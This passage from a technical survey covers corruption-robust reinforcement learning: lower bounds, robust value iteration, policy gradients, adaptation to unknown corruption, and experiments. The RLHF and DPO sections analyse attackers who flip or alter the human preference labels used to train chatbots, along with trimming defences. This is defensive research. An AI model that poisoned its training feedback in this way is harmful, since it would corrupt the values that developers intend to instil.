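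No algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap smaller than order dHε, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a process in which the learner moves down a tree of states and then repeats one action for the rest of the episode. For example, suppose there are 100 state-action pairs and ε = 0.001. In world 1, one action gives an average reward of 0.05 and all others give 0. In world 2, the least sampled action also gives a reward, with an average of 0.1. This action makes up at most 1% of the data, so its positive rewards make up at most about 0.1%, and the adversary can usually set all of them to 0. The data then look the same in both worlds, and any policy the learner chooses falls at least 0.025 per step short of the best policy in one of them.

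We saw earlier that a strong adversary can concentrate on the rarest pair. This proof also shows that some pair must be rare, because 100 pairs can't all have a share above 1%. The lower bound therefore holds even if the learner decides how to collect the data, as long as it doesn't know the environment in advance.

In supervised learning, the error from corruption need not grow with the dimension. A supervised learner makes predictions on the same mix of cases it trained on, so an error on a rare case adds little to the average. In the example, the adversary shifts one mean reward by 0.1, but the average error over the dataset is only 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001, which is ε. A policy, however, can choose the rare action at every step and incur the full error of 0.1 each time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a multi-task effect, because the learner has to estimate d separate means from one mixed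 dataset and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can falsify all the data about some pair, and robust learning becomes impossible in the worst case.

An adversary that can replace whole tuples can cause the factor d without seeing the data first, because it can turn randomly selected tuples into false observations of the rarest pair. Under Huber contamination of rewards alone, as in the work of Maity and Mitra, every pair has about the same share of false rewards, so the argument for the factor d fails.

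### Robust least-squares value iteration

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, R-LSVI, works backwards from the last step of the episode, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow. It splits the data at random into H parts, one for each step. At step h, the learner does the following:

1. For each tuple in part h, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state.
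2. It fits these sums as a linear function of the features, using a robust regression method.
3. If coverage is poor, it subtracts a bonus that is larger where there is less data.
4. It limits the results to the possible range and takes the largest value over all actions as the value of each state.

Splitting the data makes the values from step h+1 independent of the data in part h. The analysis relies only on a known error bound for the robust regression method, so any method that satisfies the bound will work.

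**With full coverage.** Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ over the data, where φ(s,a) is the feature vector. If every pair has its own feature, ξ is the share of the rarest pair. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d. If the standard deviation of the reward noise is at most H, the bound without logarithms is

gap ≤ H^(5/2) · poly(d)/(ξ√N) + H³ε/ξ,

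where poly(d) is some power of d. This needs no bonus. For the best possible coverage, ξ of order 1/d, the corruption term is H³dε. It matches the lower bound in ε and d but exceeds it by a factor of H². One factor of H seems to be slack in the proof. It would cover the case in which all the false tuples land in the same part of the data, which a random split makes very unlikely.

The sample-size term depends on N and ξ in the same way as the clean-data result for this algorithm, which is H³d/(ξ√N) with ordinary regression. Its dependence on d could be worse, depending on the robust regression method.

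**Without full coverage.** A dataset may say nothing about large parts of the environment and still contain enough information to find a good policy. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the relative condition number κ. In a table, κ is the largest ratio between how often a target policy visits a pair and that pair's share of the data. If the policy spends 20% of its time at a pair that makes up 2% of the data, κ is at least 10. The bonus in step 3 makes the learner pessimistic, so it avoids actions that look good only because there is little evidence about them. For any target policy with finite κ,

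gap ≤ H^(5/2) · √κ · poly(d)/√N + H²d√(κε).

The sample-size term again depends on N and κ in the same way as with clean data. The corruption term is of order √ε, but the lower bound is of order ε.

The square root arises because, without full coverage, the regression method guarantees only an average squared error of order ε over the data. For a pair with a share p of the data, this allows an error of √(ε/p). If rewards are bounded and the learner keeps a separate average for each pair, the adversary can shift that average by only about ε/p. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first error is 0.1 and the second is 0.01. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues had used a bonus of the ε/p kind for online learning, but with linear features it can grow very large in directions with little data. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, neither bonus was tight, and they expect that closing the gap will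 require a new one. Zhang and colleagues' bonus also contains ε, so the learner has to know ε.

### General function classes

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) allow nonlinear value functions, such as neural networks. Their adversary interferes while the data are being collected, so a false next state changes the rest of that episode. They measure corruption over n episodes with a budget ζ, which they define through Bellman operators, as Wei and colleagues do.

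The method gives less weight to uncertain samples, as in the online algorithms. An online learner can set each weight when the sample arrives, but offline all the samples are present at once, and the uncertainty of each depends on the weights of the others. Ye and colleagues therefore start with equal weights, compute the uncertainties, lower the weights to match, and repeat. Lowering the weights reduces the effective amount of data, so the uncertainties can only rise and the weights can only fall. The procedure stops once no weight changes by more than a factor of 2 in one round, which is accurate enough for the proof.

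For linear MDPs in which the total reward per episode is at most 1, the gap is, up to logarithms,

Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n.

The first term matches the bound for pessimistic value iteration, the clean-data algorithm that the method builds on. The second matches a lower bound that Ye and colleagues adapt from Zhang and colleagues. Without weights, the corruption term would be of order √(ζ/n), ignoring the dependence on d, as it is for unweighted online methods.

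This improvement doesn't show whether √ε is necessary when coverage is poor. The bound above also requires a "well-explored" dataset, which in the linear case means full coverage, although the paper's abstract mentions coverage of a single policy. With single-policy coverage alone, the theorem contains a coefficient that depends on the weights, and therefore on the amount of corruption.

### Corrupted human preferences

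In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, the learner has no numerical rewards. People compare two trajectories, such as two answers to the same question, and say which they prefer. The usual model assumes that each trajectory has a hidden reward and that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 0 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r₁)).

A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of about 73%.

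*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers N such comparisons. An attacker inspects them and changes the preferences, the trajectories or both in up to εN of them. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but under this report's definitions it is strong contamination.

False preference labels cause an error that more data can't remove, even though a label has only two possible values and so can't be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are two possible answers, and people prefer the first with probability 0.51 in one world and 0.49 in the other. The true reward difference is ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 in the first world and −0.04 in the second. By flipping about 1% of the labels, an attacker can make the data look evenly split in both worlds. The learner then can't tell them apart, so it loses at least 0.02 on average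 in one of them. In general, the unavoidable loss is at least of order ε.

The method of Mandal and colleagues turns the problem into offline learning with ordinary rewards:

1. Estimate the hidden reward function from the comparisons with a robust method.
2. Form a confidence set of reward functions that explain the data almost as well.
3. Choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function in this set, using a robust offline algorithm such as R-LSVI.

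Step 1 uses a trimmed form of maximum likelihood. The learner looks for the reward function and the subset of (1−ε)N comparisons that fit each other best. It alternates between keeping the comparisons most likely under the current reward function and refitting the reward function to them. If the current estimate gives answer A a 95% chance of beating answer B, a label in favour of B is among the first it drops. Some of the dropped labels will be genuine, because people sometimes prefer B. Since the attacker may also have changed the trajectories, the learner first rescales their features and filters out extreme ones.

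The power of ε depends on the coverage condition. The table omits all other factors.

| Coverage condition | Order of the penalty | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε · exp(√(log(1/ε))) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

**Uniform coverage.** The differences between the two trajectories in a pair must vary in every direction of the feature space. The estimated reward function is then close to the true one, and the learner can skip step 2. Mandal and colleagues write the penalty as ε^(1−o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as ε shrinks. This nearly matches the lower bound, but for ε = 0.01 the penalty is hardly smaller than √ε. The full bound also has a factor of exp(2L), where L limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector. L can be as large as √H, so for episodes of 100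 steps this factor can reach e²⁰, or about 485 million. The factor presumably comes from the logistic model, in which comparisons between very unequal trajectories are almost certain, so it is hard to estimate the size of the difference from them.

**Relative condition number.** If the data cover only a target policy, many reward functions may fit them. The learner has to search the confidence set for the reward function under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy. The reference is needed because adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward leaves all comparisons unchanged. The search moves downhill in small steps, so it needs the slope of the optimal value with respect to the reward parameters.

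R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the learner has to compute the slope from differences between estimated values. If each value has an error of e and the learner compares points a distance u apart, the slope has an error of about e/u, plus an error of order u from smoothing. Choosing u = √e minimizes the total, leaving an error of order √e. For R-LSVI, e is of order √ε, so the error in the slope is of order ε^(1/4).

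**Generalised coverage ratio.** Mandal and colleagues also use a different condition, on how well the data cover the target policy's average feature vector. They construct a new offline algorithm that returns a policy and an estimate of that policy's average feature vector. This average is the slope used in the search, because a policy's value is the inner product of its average features and the reward parameters. Estimating it directly avoids the second square root and reduces the number of calls to the offline algorithm from order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ to order 1/ε when the other constants are fixed. With H = d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is about 3 trillion. Neither of the two weaker coverage conditions implies the other, so the √ε result doesn't replace the ε^(1/4) result.

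The theorems assume that N is large enough for the corruption term to dominate, at least of order 1/ε² or 1/ε³ depending on the condition. According to a footnote in the paper, most of the bounds have the form g(ε) + c/√N, where the second term shrinks at the clean-data rate. The bound for the relative condition number seems to be an exception, because it contains the square root of R-LSVI's error. That error includes a term of order 1/√N, so the sample-size term becomes N^(−1/4).

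### Random and adversarial label flips

Much of the newer work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides robust methods into those that assume an explicit model of the noise and those that optimize for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the data.

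The simplest noise model flips each label independently with a known probability q. If people prefer the first answer with probability p, the learner sees a preference for it with probability

q + (1−2q)p.

The learner can solve this equation for p, so the flips cause no lasting error. They only multiply the random error in the estimate of p, by about 1/(1−2q) when the two answers are almost equally popular. For q = 0.1, this factor is 1.25. The error still shrinks at the clean-data rate of 1/√N, with no added term. This relies on the flips being random and on knowing q, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* warns that such assumptions may be unrealistic.

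Methods that optimize for the worst case among nearby distributions don't need a noise model. If "nearby" means within a total variation distance of ε, these distributions include all Huber contamination at level ε. But a learner that keeps ε fixed guards against corruption even when the data is clean, so it may choose a suboptimal policy. The sample-size term in its error can shrink at the usual rate while an additive error remains.

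*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Its starting point is that flipping a label changes the pair's contribution to the DPO gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the current policy parameters. For policies that are linear in the features before normalisation, this is because the original and flipped contributions point in opposite directions along the feature difference between the two answers, and their lengths always add up to the same total.

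Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact, whether or not their labels are false, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but gradually lowers the weight of those with a high impact. If an adversary flips K of the N labels, the average gradient changes by at most K/N times the largest change that a flip can make to a single pair's gradient. Removing the pairs where this change would be largest therefore limits the attack's effect to a multiple of ε = K/N. This bound doesn't show how fast the error shrinks as N grows.

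*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) adds a requirement to protect the data's privacy. For both RLHF and DPO, it bounds the error of the estimated parameters and then converts this into a bound on the suboptimality gap. Like Mandal and colleagues, it treats uniform coverage and the relative condition number separately. The example with two answers still applies to all of these methods under adversarial flips, so none can avoid a loss of order ε in the worst case.

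### Policy gradients with corrupted episodes

A policy gradient method collects its own data by running the current policy for a batch of episodes. It uses the results to improve the policy, then repeats. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary corrupt up to a fraction ε of all episodes. The adversary knows the environment and the algorithm. At each step of a corrupted episode, it sees the learner's action and the genuine reward and next state before it decides what to replace.

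No algorithm can guarantee a gap below ε/(2(1−γ)), because the adversary can make two environments with different best policies look alike. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.05.

The standard method in this study is natural policy gradient. In each iteration, the learner runs M episodes and fits a linear function φ(s,a)ᵀw to the observed sums of rewards, which estimates the value of each action under the current policy π. It then makes actions with high estimates more likely:

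π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η · φ(s,a)ᵀw ),

where η is the step size. With |A| actions and a limit W on the length of w, the average gap over T iterations is at most of order

(W/(1−γ)) · √(log|A|/T) + average of √( |A|κe_t/(1−γ)³ ).

Here e_t is the mean squared error of the fit in iteration t. The number κ is again a relative condition number, but it now compares the states the optimal policy visits with the distribution from which the learner can start its episodes.

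If all false rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared error e_t is at most of order ε_t + 1/√M, where ε_t is the corrupted share of episodes in iteration t. Taking the square root gives a corruption term of order √ε. The adversary gains nothing by concentrating the corruption in a few iterations, because the average of √ε_t can't exceed the square root of the average of ε_t.

Zhang and colleagues call this a natural robustness, since the algorithm is unmodified and doesn't need to know ε. The robustness depends on the bound on false rewards. Under the same bound, vanilla Q-learning is also robust to false rewards in Huber's model, which shift the values its table converges to by at most ε/(1−γ). Zhang and colleagues allow a stronger adversary, which can also falsify transitions and choose which episodes to corrupt.

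The constants are again large. For a table of values, the penalty is of order √(|A|κε/(1−γ)⁵). With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 45, but no policy can lose more than 10. If we ignore the hidden constants, the bound is informative only when fewer than about one episode in 2,000 is false.

The sample-size term shrinks more slowly than in the other settings. It has a 1/√T part from the T iterations and an M^(−1/4) part from the M episodes in each iteration. For K = MT episodes in total, the best choice is M = T², which gives K^(−1/6), so halving this error takes 64 times as much data. The analysis gives the same rate when ε = 0, so corruption doesn't slow the method down, but the rate is much slower than 1/√K.

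Ordinary regression fails if false rewards can be arbitrarily large. The filtered version of the algorithm uses a robust regression method instead, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds a policy with a gap of order ε^(1/4). By the bound above, this gap corresponds to a squared regression error of order √ε. In their offline paper, they assume a robust regression method with a squared error of order ε, which would bring the gap back to order √ε. But that assumption applies to sub-Gaussian noise, while the policy gradient result requires only finite variance. The exponent 1/4 may therefore come from the regression method rather than the problem itself. Both √ε and ε^(1/4) are larger than the lower bound, which is of order ε.

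The bound for natural policy gradient has no explicit factor d, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage, but κ and |A| can take its place. Consider again one good arm hidden among K arms, where the adversary sees the learner's choice. If the good arm's mean reward is a small multiple of Kε, the adversary can replace every positive reward with 0. A learner that sees only zeros must choose some arms only rarely, and the good one may be among them, so a loss of order Kε per step is unavoidable. The number κ stays small only if the learner can start episodes in states that a good policy would visit, which is a form of outside help.

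### When the policy changes its own environment

Sometimes the environment reacts to the policy. For example, a recommender system changes its users' tastes, which changes the data they produce. In performative reinforcement learning, the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. The aim is to find a stable policy, which is one that is optimal in the environment it creates. A standard approach is repeated retraining, in which the learner deploys a policy, collects data, computes the best policy for these data, deploys that one, and repeats the process. This converges if the environment reacts only mildly to policy changes and the objective contains a strong enough penalty, (λ/2)‖x‖², where x lists how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

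*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds Huber contamination of rewards and next states. In each round, the learner solves its optimisation problem using gradients estimated from the data. For gradients that involve rewards, it computes a robust mean of each coordinate by averaging the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to the median. With m samples per gradient, the error is of order 1/√m + ε, multiplied by factors that grow as the rarest state-action pair becomes rarer.

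This estimator has a weakness similar to that of Robust-TD. Each coordinate belongs to one state-action pair, and a sample contributes zero to every coordinate except its own. If a pair makes up a smaller fraction of the data than ε, the learner discards all its nonzero values and the average is zero. With 100 equally frequent pairs, this happens to every pair when ε is above 1%.

An error in the gradients causes a loss of the same order in the objective. The final guarantee, however, concerns the distance between the learner's visit frequencies and those of a stable policy. Near the optimum, the penalty makes the objective curve like a parabola, so a loss of g still allows a distance of order √(g/λ). The distance is therefore of order

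√( (1/√m + ε)/λ ),

plus terms that depend on neither m nor ε. The corruption term is of order √ε, and the sample-size term is m^(−1/4). The same proof gives m^(−1/4) for clean data. The remaining terms come from limits on the variables in the optimisation and from the random exploration that keeps every pair in the data, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero even without corruption.

Pollatos and colleagues prove that their optimisation step handles errors in the gradients as well as any deterministic method could, up to constants, but they leave open whether the final √ε is necessary. It seems avoidable when only the rewards are false. With fixed transitions, the best visit frequencies are the point in the feasible set closest to R/λ, where R is the list of mean rewards. Since the feasible set is convex, an error of length b in R moves this point by at most b/λ. A learner that estimated the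 rewards to within order ε and solved the problem exactly would have an error of order ε/λ in each round. False next states also change the feasible set, so this argument doesn't cover them.

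## What must the learner know in advance?

Most of the robust algorithms take the amount of corruption as an input. The trimmed mean uses ε to set its clipping limits, weighted regression uses C to set its weights, and pessimistic offline methods use ε to set their bonus. In practice, nobody knows these numbers. A learner can always use an upper bound instead, but the added error then grows with the bound, even if the data are clean. In some settings, an algorithm can make the added error depend only on the corruption that actually occurs, but in others no algorithm can do this.

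### An upper bound on ε

Maity and Mitra point out that Robust Async-Q works with any upper bound ε̄ on the corruption fraction, and that ε̄ then replaces ε in the guarantee. If the learner assumes 0.04 and the true fraction is 0.0001, the √ε term is 20 times as large, because it uses 0.2 instead of 0.01. The estimator can't use a bound much higher than 0.04, because its clipping limits don't exist above 1/24.

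This error can be real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a reward is 2.5 on 20% of visits and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. With ε̄ = 0.04 and unlimited data, the clipping limits are the 48th and 52nd percentiles of the observed rewards. Both are 0, so the estimate is also 0. In a process with one state, one action and γ = 0.9, the learner then estimates Q* as 0 instead of 5, even though none of the data are corrupted. With ε̄ = 0.0001, the upper limit is 2.5 and the estimate is correct.

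A bound that is too low is more dangerous. If the learner assumes a bound of 0.0001 and the adversary inserts huge rewards in 1% of cases, the upper clipping limit is itself a false reward, and the trimmed mean protects no better than an ordinary average. The threshold in Robust Async-Q still caps the reward estimates, but the adversary can choose false rewards that put the estimates just below the cap.

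A learner that knows σ could probably infer a suitable ε̄ from the data with a standard statistical method. It computes a trimmed mean for each of the guesses 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 and so on, and puts an interval around each mean with a margin equal to its error bound. It then picks the smallest guess whose interval overlaps the intervals of all larger guesses. With high probability, the intervals for all guesses of at least ε contain the true mean, so they overlap. The learner therefore picks either the smallest guess that is at least ε, which is less than 2ε if ε is above 0.0001, or a guess below ε. Either way, its interval overlaps the interval for the smallest guess that is at least ε, and its error is at most three times that guess's margin, so not knowing ε would increase the error bound by only a constant factor.

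This fails if the learner knows neither σ nor ε. Suppose it sees a reward of 1,000 once in a hundred visits and 0 otherwise. If the data are clean, the estimate should converge to the mean, 10. If the large rewards are corrupted, the true reward is always 0, and a penalty of order σ√ε means an error of only about 0.1, even with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. No estimate can be that close to 0 and also converge to 10. Robust Async-RAQ, the variant for unknown reward statistics, therefore needs a bound on ε. Maity and Mitra leave an algorithm that needs neither ε nor λ_min to future work.

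### Running several guesses at once

In online learning, the learner can test its guesses about C by acting on them. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses this to achieve regret of order √T + C without knowing C. Its method, COBE, runs several base algorithms that are robust when C is known, each with a different guess for C. A base algorithm with a high guess is safe but may explore more than necessary, while one with a low guess explores less but may fail.

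COBE has a base algorithm for each of the guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1), 2^(k+2) and so on for C, and it picks one at random to act in each round. For T = 1,000,000, the lowest guess is about √T = 1,000, since a smaller C wouldn't change the order of √T + C. COBE picks the algorithm for this guess in about half the rounds, the one for 2,000 in a quarter, the one for 4,000 in an eighth, and so on.

The adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so an algorithm that acts in a share α of the rounds encounters only about αC of it. The algorithm for C = 4,000 has to tolerate only about 500, as do all the others. Preparing for a high C therefore carries no greater penalty than preparing for a low one.

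COBE also compares the algorithms with each other, after dividing each one's total reward by its share of the rounds to make the totals comparable. Suppose that after 100,000 rounds the algorithm with the lowest guess has earned an average of 0.5 per round and the next one 0.7. Their scaled totals are 50,000 and 70,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, noise, exploration and tolerated corruption can explain a difference of only about 4,000, so the lowest guess must be wrong. COBE drops it and restarts with the remaining guesses.

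Wei and colleagues prove that false alarms are very unlikely while the corruption so far is at most 2^k. They also prove that as long as there is no alarm, every algorithm has done nearly as well as one whose guess is high enough, so a wrong guess adds little regret before COBE detects it. Each run adds regret of at most order √T + C, and there are at most about log T runs. For tabular MDPs, the resulting regret bound matches the one for known C, up to logarithms and powers of H.

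An extended version, G-COBE, achieves regret of min{1/Δ, √T} + C, where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. COBE can't do this because comparing algorithms adds about √T regret. G-COBE starts with lower guesses and identifies the policy used most often by the algorithm with the lowest guess. It then follows that policy in most rounds, while a second learner that is not allowed to use it searches for a better one in the rest. If the second learner does too well, G-COBE doubles its guess and restarts. The proof requires a single best policy and, in its basic form, a fixed initial state.

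For linear problems, the results depend on how much computation is acceptable. Some of the bounds replace C with

C_r = √(T · Σ c_t²),

where c_t is the corruption in round t.

| Problem | Efficient algorithm | Inefficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, same actions in every round | √T + C | not needed |
| Linear contextual bandit, changing actions | √T + C_r | √T + C |
| Linear MDP | √T + C_r | √T + C |
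| Nonlinear value functions of low complexity | none | √T + C_r |

The difference between C and C_r depends on how the adversary spreads its corruption. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, C_r is also 1,000 if the adversary changes every reward by 0.001, but about 32,000 if it changes 1,000 rewards by 1 each.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the inefficient algorithm for contextual bandits has to search a non-convex set, the intersection of exponentially many other sets. They point out that COBE can avoid this search by using their weighted regression as its base algorithm, which gives regret of order d√T + dC when C is unknown.

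### When the adversary sees the chosen action

COBE assumes that the adversary acts before the learner draws its action. The main results of He and colleagues concern an adversary that sees the chosen action first. These results count only the corruption of chosen actions, so attacking an action that the learner rarely takes adds little to the total.

Their learner fixes a tolerance C̄ in advance and sets its weights as if C equaled C̄. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, the only guarantee is the trivial one, of order T. The table shows these bounds for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, without constants and logarithms.

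| Tolerance C̄ | Regret if C ≤ C̄ | Regret if C > C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | no useful bound |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | no useful bound |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | no useful bound |

He et al. prove that every algorithm has such a limit. If an algorithm's regret is at most R in all clean problems, then corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T in some problem.

For example, suppose T = 1,000,000, R = 10,000 and there are eleven actions. In a clean problem, the first action always gives 0.5 and the others give 0. Each wrong choice loses 0.5, so on average the learner takes the other ten actions at most 20,000 times in total, and at least one of them at most 2,000 times. Now suppose that this action really gives 1, but the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner takes it. The learner gets the same data as in the clean problem, so it behaves the same way. By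 Markov's inequality, an adversary's budget of 4,000 lasts for the whole run with probability at least one half, and the learner then loses about 500,000.

A learner with the best possible clean regret, d√T, can therefore tolerate corruption only up to order √T. Tolerating more requires higher regret on clean data. The algorithm of He and colleagues achieves the best possible trade-off, up to logarithms, if C̄ = R/d. Wei and colleagues note that a C² penalty is unavoidable against this adversary when C is unknown. This is consistent with the √T limit, because C² reaches T when C reaches √T.

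Ye and colleagues use the same kind of tolerance, C̄, in their 2024 work on false transitions. The corruption term changes from C·H·D to C̄·H·D, and when C exceeds C̄, the bound is again only of order T. If the learner sets C̄ = √(T·log|𝓜|/D), its regret has the same order as on clean data for every C up to C̄. With log|𝓜| = D = 10 and a million episodes, C̄ is 1,000.

### Why a fixed dataset can make adaptation impossible

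An offline learner can't test a guess by collecting more data. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no algorithm can both find a near-optimal policy from clean data and remain robust to corruption. This holds even if the learner knows how much of the data an adversary would corrupt, but not whether there is one.

The proof uses two actions. Suppose a share p of the data comes from action 1 and the rest from action 2, and each reward is 0 or 1. The average observed reward is 1/2 + ε/(2p) for action 1 and 1/2 for action 2. These data have two explanations:

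- The data are clean, and action 1 is better by ε/(2p).
- The true mean of action 1 is 1/2 − ε/(2p), and the adversary has changed εN of its rewards from 0 to 1. Action 2 is then better by ε/(2p).

A learner whose suboptimality gap vanishes on every clean dataset must choose action 1. If the second explanation is true, it loses ε/(2p), which equals 1/2 when p = ε, no matter how small ε is.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 samples and ε = 0.01. About 100 samples come from action 1, and all of them have a reward of 1. The rest come from action 2, and half of those have a reward of 1. Either action 1 always gives a reward of 1, or it never does and the adversary has rewritten all of its rewards. The number of samples from action 1 varies by chance and sometimes exceeds the adversary's limit, so the theorem's loss of 1/2 holds only with probability at least 1/4.

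A learner that guards against ε = 0.01 avoids this mistake. It subtracts a pessimism bonus of order √(ε/p), which is 1 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2. This leaves estimates of 0 and 0.4, so it chooses action 2. If the data were clean, that choice would lose 1/2. This loss is within its guarantee because the relative condition number κ for a policy that takes action 1 is 1/p = 100, so √(κε) = 1. For a policy that takes action 2, κ is about 1 and the guarantee is much stricter.

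With full coverage, the learner doesn't need to know ε if its robust regression method works without it. If rewards have a known range and the learner averages each pair separately, even the ordinary average is enough, because its error of about ε/ξ for a pair that makes up a share ξ of the data is unavoidable.

An online learner can also avoid the construction by trying both actions equally often. Action 1 then makes up half the data, so an adversary with ε = 0.01 can shift the average of action 1 by only about 0.02.

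### When the learner can adapt

In each impossible case, the same data can be explained with or without corruption. A learner whose error must vanish on clean data has to answer as if these data were clean. If they are in fact corrupted, its error is the full distance between that answer and the correct one. Adaptation is therefore possible only if this distance is at most of the same order as the penalty when ε or C is known.

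The table compares the two quantities without constants and horizon factors.

| Setting | Error from trusting corrupted data | Penalty for known ε or C | Can the learner adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, σ known | σ√ε | σ√ε | yes |
| Mean reward, σ unknown | unlimited | σ√ε | no |
| Online, adversary acts before the choice | C | C | yes |
| Online, adversary sees the choice | T, once C passes about R/d | dC | no |
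| Offline, full coverage | ε/ξ | ε/ξ | yes |
| Offline, partial coverage | ε/p | √(κε) | no |

More information about genuine rewards, or control over which data to collect, can thus make adaptation possible. In the fourth row, the learner chooses its data, but to keep regret low on clean data it must take actions that look inferior so rarely that the adversary can falsify all of their rewards.

### Visit frequencies, mixing time and memory

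Robust Async-Q also needs the minimum visitation probability λ_min to set its burn-in time, threshold and step size. Maity and Mitra observe that analyses of Q-learning on clean data routinely assume the learner knows λ_min. The learner could estimate it by counting visits, since the adversary falsifies only rewards, but Maity and Mitra know of no finite-time guarantee for this approach, even for vanilla Q-learning.

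In the earlier example with 100 equally frequent pairs, λ_min is 0.01 and the run has a million steps. If the learner assumes 0.001, burn-in takes about 1.4 million steps, so the run ends before the first real update. If it assumes 0.1, the step size is a tenth of what it should be. The initial error is then multiplied by about T^(−0.1) instead of 1/T, so a quarter of it remains at the end. Burn-in also stops after about 14,000 steps, when each pair has only about 140 rewards.

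On a single trajectory, the learner also needs an upper bound on the mixing time to decide how far apart to space the samples it keeps. A bound ten times too high leaves a tenth as many samples and increases the 1/√T term by a factor of about 3. If the bound is too low, the kept samples remain correlated and the proof no longer applies. The learner must also fix T in advance, because the step size and the failure probability of each trimmed mean depend on it.

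Robust Async-Q also needs a lot of memory, because it stores the whole reward history of every pair. In the example with 100 pairs, its error bound, with logarithms included, takes about 240 billion steps to fall to the level set by corruption. At eight bytes per reward, the history would then fill about 1.9 terabytes, while the table of values needs 800 bytes. BR-Async-Q uses only the current epoch's rewards and can discard them afterwards. Over the 7 billion steps that its own bound needs, it would store about 15 million rewards at a time, or 0.12 gigabytes.

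The trimmed mean's clipping limits come from one half of the data. Once that half contains a large enough multiple of log(1/δ₁)/ε rewards, more calibration data improve only the constant in the √ε term. The learner could probably then fix the limits, clip each new reward as it arrives, and store only a running sum and a count for each pair.

If genuine rewards are deterministic, the median is exact and the learner doesn't need to know ε or σ. A classical majority-vote algorithm can find the true reward by storing one candidate and one counter per pair.

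## What do the experiments test?

The published experiments show that robust methods withstand attacks that ruin vanilla Q-learning and vanilla TD, but don't test the two-term bound. None compares learning speed on corrupted and clean data, or checks whether the remaining error grows like √ε. Most of the attacks use such large false rewards that clipping rewards to a plausible range might have stopped them.

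### Q-learning on synthetic problems

In their 2026 paper on asynchronous data, Maity and Mitra test their algorithms on three synthetic problems. In each, they corrupt 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the rewards and average the results over 100 runs.

| | Grid world | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Actions | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
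| Mean rewards | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 5 |
| Shift in a false reward | −10,000 | −100,000 | −10^t at step t |

The experiments compare the robust algorithms only with vanilla Q-learning. In every problem, vanilla Q-learning has a large error, while the robust algorithms settle near Q*. The results appear as error curves, without a list of final errors.

In the grid world with ε = 0.01, the attack lowers every mean reward by 100, so the vanilla error should be about 100/(1−0.7), or 333, in every entry of the limiting table. No entry of Q* exceeds 33. Lowering every entry by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so a learner that acted on the limiting table would still choose the best one. The experiment therefore shows that the attack ruins the value estimates, but doesn't show that it leads to bad decisions.

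The attack on the third problem is too extreme to be informative. Double-precision numbers only go up to about 10^308, so after a few hundred steps a false reward of −10^t becomes minus infinity in an ordinary program, and a single such reward would permanently ruin the vanilla table.

In one experiment without corruption, Maity and Mitra draw the reward noise from a heavy-tailed distribution, a scaled Student t, with variances from 1 to 10. This noise makes vanilla Q-learning do much worse, while Robust Async-Q remains stable. A trimmed mean can therefore help even when nobody is attacking. But this experiment doesn't show whether Robust Async-Q learns as fast on corrupted data as vanilla Q-learning does on clean data.

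### Attacks that change decisions

Maity and Mitra also use three environments from Gymnasium, a standard software library for reinforcement learning. Here the adversary falsifies only the reward for one crucial event, with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

| Environment | Task | Falsified reward | False values | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Cross an 8 × 8 grid without falling into a hole | +1 for reaching the goal | −10 to −10⁹ | 90,000 |
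| CliffWalking | Reach a goal beside a cliff, at a cost of 1 per step | −100 for stepping off the cliff | +10 to +100,000 | 80,000 |
| Taxi | Pick up a passenger and drop them off, at a cost of 1 per step | +20 for a correct drop-off | −10 to −1,000,000 | 80,000 |

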